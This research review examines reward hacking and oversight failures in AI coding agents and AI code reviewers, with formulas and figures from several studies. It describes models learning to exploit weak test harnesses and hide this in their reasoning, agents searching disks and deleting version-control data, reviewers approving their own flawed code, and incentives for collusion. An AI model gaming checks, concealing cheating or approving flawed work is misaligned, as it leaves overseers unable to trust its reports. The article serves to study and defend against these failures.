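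Training can also reinforce a tendency that doesn't itself increase reward, if it tends to accompany good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggested this to explain their rubric results, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated it with a simple simulated policy whose rewards depended only on the quality of its actions. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, predicts the effect from the covariance between a trait and success. So if a model's best attempts included thoughts about the grader, training could reinforce those thoughts even if they didn't improve the attempts.

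These are toy models, and the argument about variety assumes that rewarding reasoning about the grader on one type of task makes it more common on the others, which may not be true of every model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers should be able to use it to test such arguments on real training runs.

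### How easily models learn to cheat on tests

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, is the best-known study of cheating learned in coding environments. It shows that a model which knows how its code will be run and tested can learn, through reinforcement learning, to use that knowledge to cheat. According to Højmark and colleagues, training on open cheating also increased misaligned behaviour beyond the coding tasks, on prompts unlike those in training. Some answers looked safe even though the reasoning behind them was misaligned.

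Højmark and colleagues found another sign that cheating can generalise when they applied their method to two models that an outside group had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in favour of the grader's preferred list style, loops or comprehensions, rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. List style has nothing to do with cheating on tests, so a narrow habit of cheating on tests wouldn't explain the increase. In Kimi K2.5, however, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

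In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) built on MacDiarmid and colleagues' method. They trained four small open models (two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B) on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. The models earned most of their reward by passing tests run by a program, or harness, with known weaknesses. A stricter harness, which had no effect on training, tested whether the code worked.

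The researchers counted a program as cheating only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak harness and failed the strict one. This rule excludes honest mistakes that happen to pass. They later checked by hand 400 programs that the rule had flagged, and all 400 were cheating.

All four models learned to cheat. In one version of the experiment, the system prompt described the tricks, and prompts that also forbade cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. In the other, the models had read synthetic documents before this training that described the tricks as misaligned behaviour, but they still learned to use them.

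In the version with documents, each model came to rely mainly on one trick. This looks more like a habit than a general search for whatever the grader rewards. The models' reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating. Gemma and Llama hid or disguised nearly all of theirs, and the Qwen models about 30%.

In a separate test, the smaller Qwen model correctly identified the tricks as cheating when asked about them in general, but when asked about using them itself, it sometimes said they would prevent cheating. It did this more often after training with a prompt that called cheating misaligned.

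In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI found the behaviour much harder to produce. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of weakness in their checks, and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried many variations, including several rounds of feedback, but the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

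EleutherAI measured cheating as the difference between scores from a weak check and a secure one. Buggy code that wasn't written to cheat also scores higher on a weak check, and such bugs caused much of the apparent cheating in the run EleutherAI illustrates.

The group then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able, each succeeding about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%.

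The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hu and colleagues used an older Qwen family and gave the models information about the tricks before or during reinforcement learning. When they trained models without that information, the models rarely passed even the weak harness. A model that almost never tries a trick is rarely rewarded for it. Commercial coding models were probably trained on a lot of text about how test software works, so their developers can't rely on the models' ignorance to prevent cheating.

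### How often current agents look for the answer

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine recent models on 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg (a video tool) and LLVM (a set of compiler tools), with three runs per task. Each agent could read but not edit a copy of the project from before the official fix. Gui had removed the later history and blocked internet access, so the agents couldn't find that fix.

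Nearly every model tried to find it anyway. The agents usually began with an honest attempt at the task, then searched the project's history for a later fix when they got stuck. Some then searched the rest of the disk or deleted data in the version-control system. Agents looked for a fix on all but two of the 20 tasks, and those two were among the easier ones.

On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for the answer in nine. Kimi K2.7 Code did so in none, apart from looking up installed packages in a task where Gui considers that ordinary engineering. With the same exception, Claude Opus 4.8 didn't search for the answer in any of the 20 tasks. A task counts if the agent tried at least once in three runs, so these figures aren't rates per run.

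Gui did not test any GPT or Qwen models. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same tools.

Gui thinks models learned to search for the answer as a shortcut, in training environments where it was sometimes available. That's plausible, but the experiment can't show it because Gui didn't observe the models' training. The experiment also doesn't separate habit from reward-seeking, since an agent aiming only to pass the tests would have good reason to search if it couldn't know that Gui had removed the answer. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, and that people who build benchmarks sometimes leave the fix in the project's data. That looks more like reasoning about the check than a fixed habit.

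Searching for someone else's fix is also less useful in normal work. A company's new feature usually has no official solution to find, and if a fix exists on another branch, using it may be right. An agent that searches the whole disk is still a security risk, because a developer's computer may hold passwords and other projects.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Cheating by one agent can affect others that were never trained to cheat. Hu and colleagues gave 14 other models code from each of their trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma models. Before solving a new problem, each recipient saw three, five or ten programs that a "teammate" had written for other tasks, with a note that all had passed the automatic grader.

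The table shows results for ten programs from the Qwen source. The first column of figures gives the share of first submissions that cheated. The last column covers only problems where the first submission failed, and gives the share in which the model cheated at least once while revising its code in response to test results.

| Model that saw the code | First submission | While revising after a failure |
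|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

GPT-5.5 almost never copied the trick on its first attempt, but it did so in about a quarter of the cases it revised after failing. That figure is uncertain because it varied considerably between the three repetitions. Most of Claude Opus 4.7's successful cheating had already passed on the first attempt, so those problems never reached the revision stage, and the drop in its rate doesn't mean that feedback made it more honest.

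The results suggest that testing only an agent's first submission can miss cheating that appears when the agent is pressed to revise, as often happens in merge review.

Capability alone doesn't explain the differences. Most of the weaker open models copied almost nothing, perhaps because they didn't recognise the trick or couldn't reproduce it. GPT-5.5 also rarely copied it in its first submission, though it presumably could have.

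The trick's appearance greatly affected how often it was copied. The Qwen source's trick resembles ordinary test infrastructure, while the Gemma source's looks unrelated to the task. With ten examples from the Gemma source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 18.6% of first submissions. Some of the copying may therefore have been careless imitation of a file that seemed to belong in the project. Such imitation would still get bad code merged, but it isn't good evidence that the model was reward-seeking.

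Written plans spread the behaviour too. Hu and colleagues had the cheating models write plans in plain language for other models to carry out. When the Qwen source wrote the plans, all 13 models tested cheated on some problems. Llama 3.3 70B had copied nothing from the Qwen source's code, but it cheated on 40.9% of problems when the planner could revise its plan after each failure. With an honest planner, no model cheated on more than 1% of problems.

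In another experiment, where the agents shared a memory of past submissions and test results, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 28.7% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 cheated in none. Coding teams already share code, plans and memories between agents, as in the examples from OpenAI and GitHub.

A model that combines several agents' work can also pass on their cheating. Hu and colleagues gave a model four candidate solutions, one of them from a cheating source, along with their test results. The final answer almost never contained cheating when an honest candidate had passed the weak tests, but when none had, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a cheating answer up to 42.7% of the time. Several models that assigned tasks to other agents also chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same model, apparently because the cheating agent's test record looked better.

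### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also tested whether cheating persists after the original source leaves. They arranged copies of one model in a chain, with each copy seeing only programs from the one before that had passed the weak tests. Cheating grows along such a chain if each copy passes on a larger share of it than it received. For a small initial share, this depends on the propagation factor:

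R = kθ / u

Here *k* is the number of example programs, θ is the chance that the model cheats after seeing exactly one example of cheating, and *u* is the chance that it passes when none of the examples cheat. A small share of cheating grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

For example, suppose a model sees five programs and has a 10% chance of copying a single bad example. If it passes 25% of problems when it sees no bad examples, R is 5 × 0.10 / 0.25 = 2, so cheating roughly doubles at each step while it is still rare. If it passes 80% instead, R is about 0.6, and cheating dies out because there is so much other passing code to copy.

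The measured values fit this pattern. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the bad examples included comments that justified the trick, and below 1 when they did not. R was also below 1 for the same model on the full set of problems, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains on hard problems, the justifications became more common and more persuasive at each step, although no one had told the models to write them.

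Adding code that really worked could stop cheating from growing in these chains. The researchers predicted that cheating would begin to decline if about 53% of the candidate programs came from a supply of programs that had passed the strict tests. Cheating persisted at 36% and declined at 53% and 69%.

The formula assumes that the model's response to examples stays fixed, and R is of little use for predicting what happens once cheating is common. The formula also describes models that see a few sample programs, whereas an agent in a real repository chooses which files to read. Still, it suggests that a few bad merges are most dangerous in parts of a codebase where agents usually fail and where comments justify the bad pattern.

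### Whether review stops the cheating

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review with the Qwen source as planner. In self-review, the coding model had to check before each submission whether its code solved the problem or exploited the grader, and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced cheating in every model tested, but most still cheated on some problems.

The researchers also used separate models as verifiers. The verifiers' prompt closely resembles merge review, since it describes a senior engineer reviewing a solution that a teammate wants merged. The verifiers blocked most of the cheating, but most of them accepted more of it when the researchers added a line saying that all the tests had passed. With that line added, the verifiers also generally accepted more cheating from proprietary models than from open ones.

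This is a problem for ordinary merge pipelines, where a reviewer may well see that the tests have passed. The verifiers took the passing result as evidence that there was no cheating, when cheating had produced it. A pipeline could hide test results from its reviewer, but then the reviewer would also lose useful information about failed tests.

A verifier can stop cheating from spreading without catching every case. If it accepts a share *h* of cheating programs and a share *g* of other passing programs, the propagation factor becomes R × h/g. With R at 3.40, cheating shrinks only if the verifier accepts cheating programs less than about 29% as often as other passing programs. If it accepts 90% of the other programs, it can accept at most about 26% of the cheating ones. At the upper end of the confidence interval for R, the limit falls to about 14%.

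When the researchers sent each rejection back to the agents and let them try again, every verifier reduced the cheating in the final answers, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. Even those verifiers rejected some genuine solutions. The tricks were also easier to recognise than the faulty path check would be, because they interfered with the tests instead of solving the problem.

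## When author and reviewer are the same model or close relatives

AI products often review their own work, according to the GitHub figures on Daniel Vaughan's blog. A reviewer that shares a model or model family with the author could let more flawed code through for four reasons.

| Mechanism | Why the reviewer approves a flawed change | Must it recognise the author? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots | It overlooks what the author overlooked | No |
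| Self-preference | It favours code like its own | Not necessarily |
| Self-attribution bias | The conversation presents the change as its own earlier work | Only through the layout of the conversation |
| Collusion | It cooperates with the author toward a shared aim | Yes |

### Overlooking the same flaw twice

A model that forgets about neighbouring folders when it writes the file-upload fix may forget about them again when it reviews the fix. Suppose the author misses this problem in a share *m* of tasks, and the reviewer would also miss it in a share *m*. Both miss it in a share

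m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two models always miss the problem in the same tasks. If *m* is 20%, both miss it in 4% of tasks when ρ is 0 and in 12% when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1 the figure is 20%, and the review achieves nothing.

Once the author has missed the problem, the reviewer's chance of missing it too is m + ρ(1 − m). If ρ is 0.5, a reviewer that misses 20% of such flaws in code by unrelated authors (m = 0.2) could miss 60% of those in code by a related model.

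The formula also applies to two reviewers. Their misses can be correlated even if nothing connects them, because some flaws are harder to spot than others. Suppose a reviewer always catches the easier half of all flaws and has a 40% chance of missing each of the rest, so it misses 20% overall. Two separate runs would both miss 16% of the harder half, or 8% of all flaws. That is twice the 4% expected if the misses were independent, and it corresponds to a ρ of 0.25.

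GitHub ran into this limit when it rebuilt Copilot's reviewer to give each change to several AI reviewers at once. A November post, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), gives the example of a reviewer with a 60% chance of flagging a particular bug. Two independent runs would flag the bug 84% of the time, and three would flag it 94%. In practice, the gains from repeating one model began to shrink after the third run, because some bugs are hard for that model to catch on any run.

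GitHub then tested whether a second model adds more than another run of the same one. It used its own benchmark, which *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes as built on representative GitHub pull requests. The two models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, came from different families. At a budget of $3 per review, the best setup with one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and the best combination of the two caught 66.2%. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same figures.

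The budget was the same, so the gain didn't come from a larger budget. But it amounts to only about one in eight of the critical bugs that the best single-model setup missed, and a third of all critical bugs still got past both models. The gain may also be slightly inflated, because GitHub picked the best result from each set of options and mixing two models gives more options to pick from. The benchmark has 219 changes, so a gap of five percentage points could reflect a fairly small number of bugs.

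The result suggests that the two families have somewhat different blind spots. It doesn't measure how much worse a model is at reviewing its own code, because the test paired two reviewers rather than a reviewer and an author.

Copilot's default setting doesn't use this mix. The default since October has been the Balanced tier, which now runs GPT-6.1 Sol three times and has GPT-6 Astra check the findings. Only the Max tier includes Claude, and its median cost per review is $7.90, compared with $1.18 for Balanced. So the default reviewers are from the same family as an OpenAI coding agent, but not the same family as Claude Code.

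From live use, GitHub estimates that Copilot's Max tier finds 67% of real issues, Balanced 61% and Lite, the cheapest, 57%. It compares Copilot's comments with the issues that other agents or humans found, so a flaw that none of them noticed doesn't count against any tier.

Voting can also cancel the benefit of a mixed panel. Lite publishes a finding only when enough of its reviewers report it. Suppose a team used the same rule with two reviewers from one model family and one from another, and required two votes. If only the third reviewer could detect a certain kind of flaw, the vote would always discard its warnings about that flaw. Balanced and Max avoid this by having an additional model check the findings instead of counting votes.

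Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* describes Rubber Duck, a review agent in Copilot's command-line tool that uses a model from a different family than the one doing the work. If a developer picks a Claude model, GPT-5.4 does the review. GitHub reports that Claude Sonnet with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming tasks. That figure compares Sonnet with and without a reviewer, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different model family and how much from having any review at all.

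The contest experiment by Xiang and colleagues compared review by the same model with review by a model from another family. GPT-5.5's solutions improved more when Claude reviewed them than when GPT-5.5 did, but Claude's solutions got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them. A reviewer from another family still has to be good at the task.

Shared blind spots do more damage if an agent trains on the reviewer's verdicts. Suppose an agent writes flaw A in 4% of its attempts and flaw B in 1%. A related reviewer tends to overlook what the agent overlooks, so it accepts A 50% of the time and B 10%. An unrelated reviewer accepts A 10% of the time and B 50%. The two reviewers would score the same on a benchmark with equal numbers of each flaw, but the agent would get flawed code approved in 2.1% of its attempts with the related reviewer and 0.9% with the unrelated one. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, the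 flaws have a higher total exposure with the related reviewer, so training reinforces more bad examples.

### Preferring familiar code

A judge that ranks its own answers highest may be biased, or its answers may really be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by using tasks with checkable answers, including short Python programs. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders and without the names of the models that wrote them.

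The models that wrote the best code were also the best judges of it, and much of their self-preference was justified. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, the largest models were right 81–89% of the time when they chose their own answer on the programming and general-knowledge tasks. But when a large model's own program was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own roughly 50–75% of the time.

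Both results can be true because strong models are usually right. Suppose a judge wrote the correct program in 80 of 100 such pairs. It chooses its own program in 76 of those 80 pairs and in 12 of the 20 where its own is wrong. Then 76 of its 88 choices in its own favour, or 86%, are correct, but it still chooses its own program in 60% of the pairs where that program is wrong. A merge gate is meant to stop bad code, so the 60% matters more there.

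Even that figure doesn't prove favouritism. A model that misunderstands a task may write a wrong program and then judge it correct because of the same misunderstanding. It would presumably also accept an identical program from an unrelated model. Some apparent self-preference therefore comes from misunderstanding the task. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem, which fits this explanation. The judges were open models from 2024, so the rates may be out of date.

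Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had several models judge the same pairs of programs, which helps show which preferences are peculiar to one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of 254 pairs, without knowing who had written either. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Haiku's program in 63.4% of the same pairs, and DeepSeek did so in 64.2%. Haiku therefore chose its own program about 11 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. The difference was about the same in pairs where both programs passed their tests or both failed.

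Haiku's preference seems to be mostly for documentation. It put a docstring, a short description of what a function does, in 98% of its programs. When it judged pairs written by two other models, it also tended to choose the documented program. Barkhordar and Thapa then removed docstrings, comments and type hints, replaced the names of local variables and standardised the layout. The programs still worked as before, but Haiku now chose its own only 47.8% of the time, against 48.9% for Gemini. The other three pairings of models had shown no clear self-preference even before these changes.

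These programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines, and most of the judges were small or fast models. If the result holds for larger changes, an unrelated agent could gain the same advantage by documenting its code as Haiku does. A team could remove the advantage by stripping comments from the code before review, but those comments might help the reviewer understand the change.

Judges can also favour their relatives. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from nine models to 596 question-answering and summarisation prompts. Both people and the nine models rated all 5,364 answers. The study then estimated how much higher each model rated its own answers and its relatives' answers than the human ratings would predict. The GPT and Claude judges favoured their relatives, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, favoured the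 older Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

The biases were small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare the self-bias of the top models to a score difference of 0.02, on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.9 and 1. A difference that small can reorder two closely matched models on a leaderboard, but it would change a merge verdict only in a borderline case. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and none of the prompts called for a code review.

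A constant bonus for code from related models would have little effect on training with GRPO, which responds only to score differences within a group of attempts. The bonus matters only when it varies between attempts, for example because the reviewer gives higher scores to code with docstrings and the agent writes them only sometimes.

Using a more capable judge may not reduce self-preference bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers to general questions. Two other models had scored the answers in each pair as about equally good. The more capable models weren't generally less biased, and some were more biased. Having the judges compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of overall, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A team could likewise have its reviewer assess security separately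 from readability, although the study didn't include code.

### Going easy on its own earlier work

A model can also become more lenient because the conversation presents a change as something it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured this in ten models by having them rate the same work in three formats:

- In a fresh context, a user's message contains the patch and asks for a rating.
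- In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's own last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real GitHub issues, and the projects' tests showed which ones worked. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well GPT-5's ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

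GPT-5 scored 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means it ranked a working and a failing patch in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context, and 8% to 11% of the time when the patch was presented as its own. The drop in score came mostly from higher ratings for the failing patches. Ratings for the working patches were already high and rose less.

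Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 patches and scored 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. The bias was therefore strongest when the model had written the code, although Khullar and colleagues found some shifts with other authors' work in other settings. A developer could miss this problem by testing a reviewer only on a fixed set of patches it didn't write, where it might score 0.99 but then drop to 0.89 on its own patches.

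To get unsafe code, the researchers planted comments in a project's files that appeared to come from a maintainer and encouraged insecure practices, including path traversal, the weakness in the file-upload example. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the bad advice, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. A fivefold rise could take the rate from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, so a team can't estimate from the multiple alone how much unsafe code to expect.

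The most extreme reversals came from tasks outside coding. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts toward harsher ratings were five to ten times less common.

Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, a model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Zhao and colleagues' note naming the judge's own family also made little difference. Starting each review in a new conversation therefore does much more to avoid self-attribution bias than hiding the author's name.

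When Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason, the bias didn't consistently shrink. Longer reasoning did reduce self-preference in Chen, Wei and colleagues' experiments, which is some evidence that the two biases have different causes. Khullar and colleagues suggest that having produced something acts as a commitment that affects the model's later judgment, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

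Most merge reviewers open the pull request in a new session with a fresh context, so self-attribution bias should affect them little, even when the same model wrote the code. The bias is more likely to affect an agent that reviews its own change before opening a pull request, as Codex does in the OpenAI workflow that Lopopolo describes. It is also more likely to affect an agent that fixes a problem and then reports, in the same conversation, that the fix is safe.

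Such checks can still be useful, since self-review reduced cheating in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The size of the bias in ordinary coding work is unclear, because Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier in short, simple exchanges. A coding session can run for hours, and the model may have only a summary of its early work by the time it checks the result.

### Collusion, and incentives that produce the same result

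Collusion means two agents deliberately coordinate. A reviewer can collude with a coding agent only if it recognises the agent as a partner and they share a goal that approving the code would serve.

Shared blind spots and self-attribution bias can look like collusion, since all three can lead a model to approve unsafe code that it wrote itself. Khullar and colleagues call their results collusion-like, although they think the models are very unlikely to have been scheming. They conclude that models can fail this way without scheming, so the failure isn't decisive evidence of it.

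Current models are poor at recognising their own code from the text alone. Barkhordar and Thapa showed five models one program at a time and asked each whether it had written the program. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 never answered yes in 1,668 tries.

The models sometimes seemed to recognise their own code better when they had to choose between two programs, but across all the pairings, how well a model did depended mostly on how often its program was the longer one. GPT-5 picked its own program over Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time, but always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 45.2% after the researchers stripped out the documentation and other surface features.

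Models can also be confidently wrong about their relatives and rivals. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to pick which of two programs Claude Opus 4.6 had written, it was right only 7.8% of the time. It usually chose the documented program, which would have been a good guess for Claude Haiku, but Opus hardly ever wrote docstrings in this test.

This is only mildly reassuring. A simple classifier trained on examples could still tell GPT-5's stripped programs from those of other models 93–96% of the time, so the code contains a signature that a model might learn to use. In merge review, the reviewer may not need that signature, because a pull request shows which account opened it, which makes a coding agent with its own account easy to identify.

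A shared aim is harder to establish, but the way developers reward agents could create something close to one. Suppose a developer gives the author and the reviewer 10 points each whenever a change merges. Careful work takes 3 points off the author's reward, perhaps through a penalty for extra computing, and a real check takes 2 off the reviewer's. A real check passes careful code and rejects hasty code. Each cell of the table lists the author's payoff first, then the reviewer's.

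| | Reviewer really checks | Reviewer approves without checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Author works carefully** | 7, 8 | 7, 10 |
| **Author works hastily** | 0, −2 | 10, 10 |

The reviewer gets a higher reward by approving without a check, whether the code is careful (10 instead of 8) or hasty (10 instead of −2). Once the reviewer approves everything, the author gets 10 for hasty work and only 7 for careful work, so both end up in the bottom right cell. They don't need to exchange a message, recognise each other or even be related, because reinforcement learning makes each of them do more of whatever gets a higher reward.

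The main problem is rewarding the reviewer for merges, not the effort of checking. If checking took no effort, the reviewer would have no reason to skip it on careful code, but it would still lose 10 points every time it rejected hasty code.

Rewarding the reviewer for correct verdicts works better, though not perfectly. Suppose it gets 10 points for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one, while the author's payoffs stay the same. A real check now always nets the reviewer 8 points. Approval without a check earns 10 if the code is careful and 0 if it is hasty, so checking is the better choice only when hasty code is common enough.

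If the reviewer checks a share *c* of changes and the author works hastily on a share *s*, neither gains by changing its behaviour when

10(1 − c) = 7 and 10(1 − s) = 8

This gives *c* = 30% and *s* = 20%. The reviewer lets 70% of the hasty changes through, so 14% of all changes are hasty ones that merge. That is much better than 100%, but the developer also needs a way to check which verdicts were correct.

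This is an argument about incentives, and nobody appears to have tested it on a real merge pipeline. No public report seems to describe a merge reviewer that noticed a flaw, recognised the author as a partner and approved the change to serve a shared aim. Researchers have observed models being lenient about their own earlier work and agents copying cheats from each other's code, but both can happen without a common goal.

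The incentive is only mild in commercial practice. Bugbot's learning process, for example, can lead it to drop warnings that developers dislike, but also to look for problems it has missed before.

A reviewer that sees a flaw and approves the change anyway isn't necessarily colluding. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in the effort study described earlier, perhaps only because it misjudged the task. A better test of collusion would keep the code the same and separately vary who appears to have written it and whether the reviewer gains from a merge. A colluding reviewer would approve more flawed code only when it recognised a partner and both stood to gain. If a reviewer were just as lenient without the reward, one of the biases above would be a more likely cause.

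### When each agent leaves the checking to the other

Agents can also let unsafe work through because each expects another to catch it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or hand it off.

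In merge review, the author might test less because a reviewer will read the code, while the reviewer assumes that the author has tested it. Suppose an agent working alone writes unsafe code in 10% of its changes. With a reviewer that catches 80% of these, unsafe code would get through in 2% of all changes. If the author tests less and writes unsafe code twice as often, that figure rises to 4%. If the reviewer also checks less carefully and catches only 60%, it rises to 8%, which is barely better than the 10% from one careful agent with no review.

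Srinivasan and colleagues found that making one agent the safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual critique didn't reliably help. An AI reviewer might therefore work better if its instructions make it responsible for the safety of the merge, rather than only asking it to comment on another agent's code.

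## Training agents without teaching them to please the reviewer

A developer who trains a coding agent can use an AI reviewer's verdicts as rewards, or use them only to measure the result. As rewards, the verdicts can teach the agent about problems that no test covers, such as a missing path check. But the agent may also learn the reviewer's mistakes, which would make the reviewer's approval weaker evidence that the code is safe. Verdicts kept out of training remain an independent measure, but the agent learns nothing from the flaws the reviewer catches.

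An independent judge can show a developer when to stop training, even if the training judge's score is still rising. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on a separate set of questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers kept rising, to 72%.

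Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, so the researchers could afford it for occasional checks but not for rewards. A developer could likewise train on a cheap reviewer and hold out a better one for checks. The held-out reviewer stays independent only if the developer uses it sparingly, because even picking the best of 50 saved versions of the agent by that reviewer's score mildly optimises for its approval.

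### Making a judge's mistakes harder to exploit

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested a remedy called rubric dropout, which changes one line of the reward calculation:

1. For each task, randomly remove about 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria, but keep at least three.
2. Score every attempt in the group on the criteria that remain.
3. Update the policy as usual, and draw a new random subset at the next step.

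All the attempts in a group share a subset of criteria because GRPO compares them with each other. A trick that raises the score on only one criterion, such as "well organised", now helps only when that criterion is in the subset. Updates that depend on a single criterion therefore become noisier than updates that depend on many. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

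The table gives Sonnet's scores for Qwen3-8B, both at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline in the science score but did not stop it. The score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping the run without dropout near its peak would have given a better science model (67.5) than running to the end with dropout (about 53). A developer needs a held-out judge to know when to stop, so the judge was more useful here than the change to the reward.

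Rubrics often contain several criteria with much the same requirement. If three such criteria are each removed independently with a 50% chance, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which improved Sonnet's scores further.

Dropout can't lower the score of an attempt that the judge credits on every criterion. Suppose the rubric for the file-upload fix asks for a path check, a passing test and a clear error message. If the judge credits the faulty `startswith` check on all three, it gets full marks no matter which criteria are dropped.

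Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the judge's scores alone and change how the policy learns from them. They argue that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy changes the reward a great deal. A judge might accept a wrong answer with one odd arrangement of brackets, for example, and reject it with a slightly different one. Their method steers the policy toward flatter regions by maximising

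average reward − γ × ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's weights change, and γ sets how strongly the method avoids steep regions. At each step, the method calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and calculates the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gives the direction in which the slope gets steeper, and the method adjusts the update away from that direction. In one set of runs, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

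Two small Qwen2.5 models were trained on school maths problems. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table compares accuracy on unseen problems after training on the judge's scores and after training on an exact check of the final answer. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, discourages the model being trained from moving far from the original.

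| Training | 0.5B model, LLM judge | 1.5B model, LLM judge | 0.5B model, exact check | 1.5B model, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

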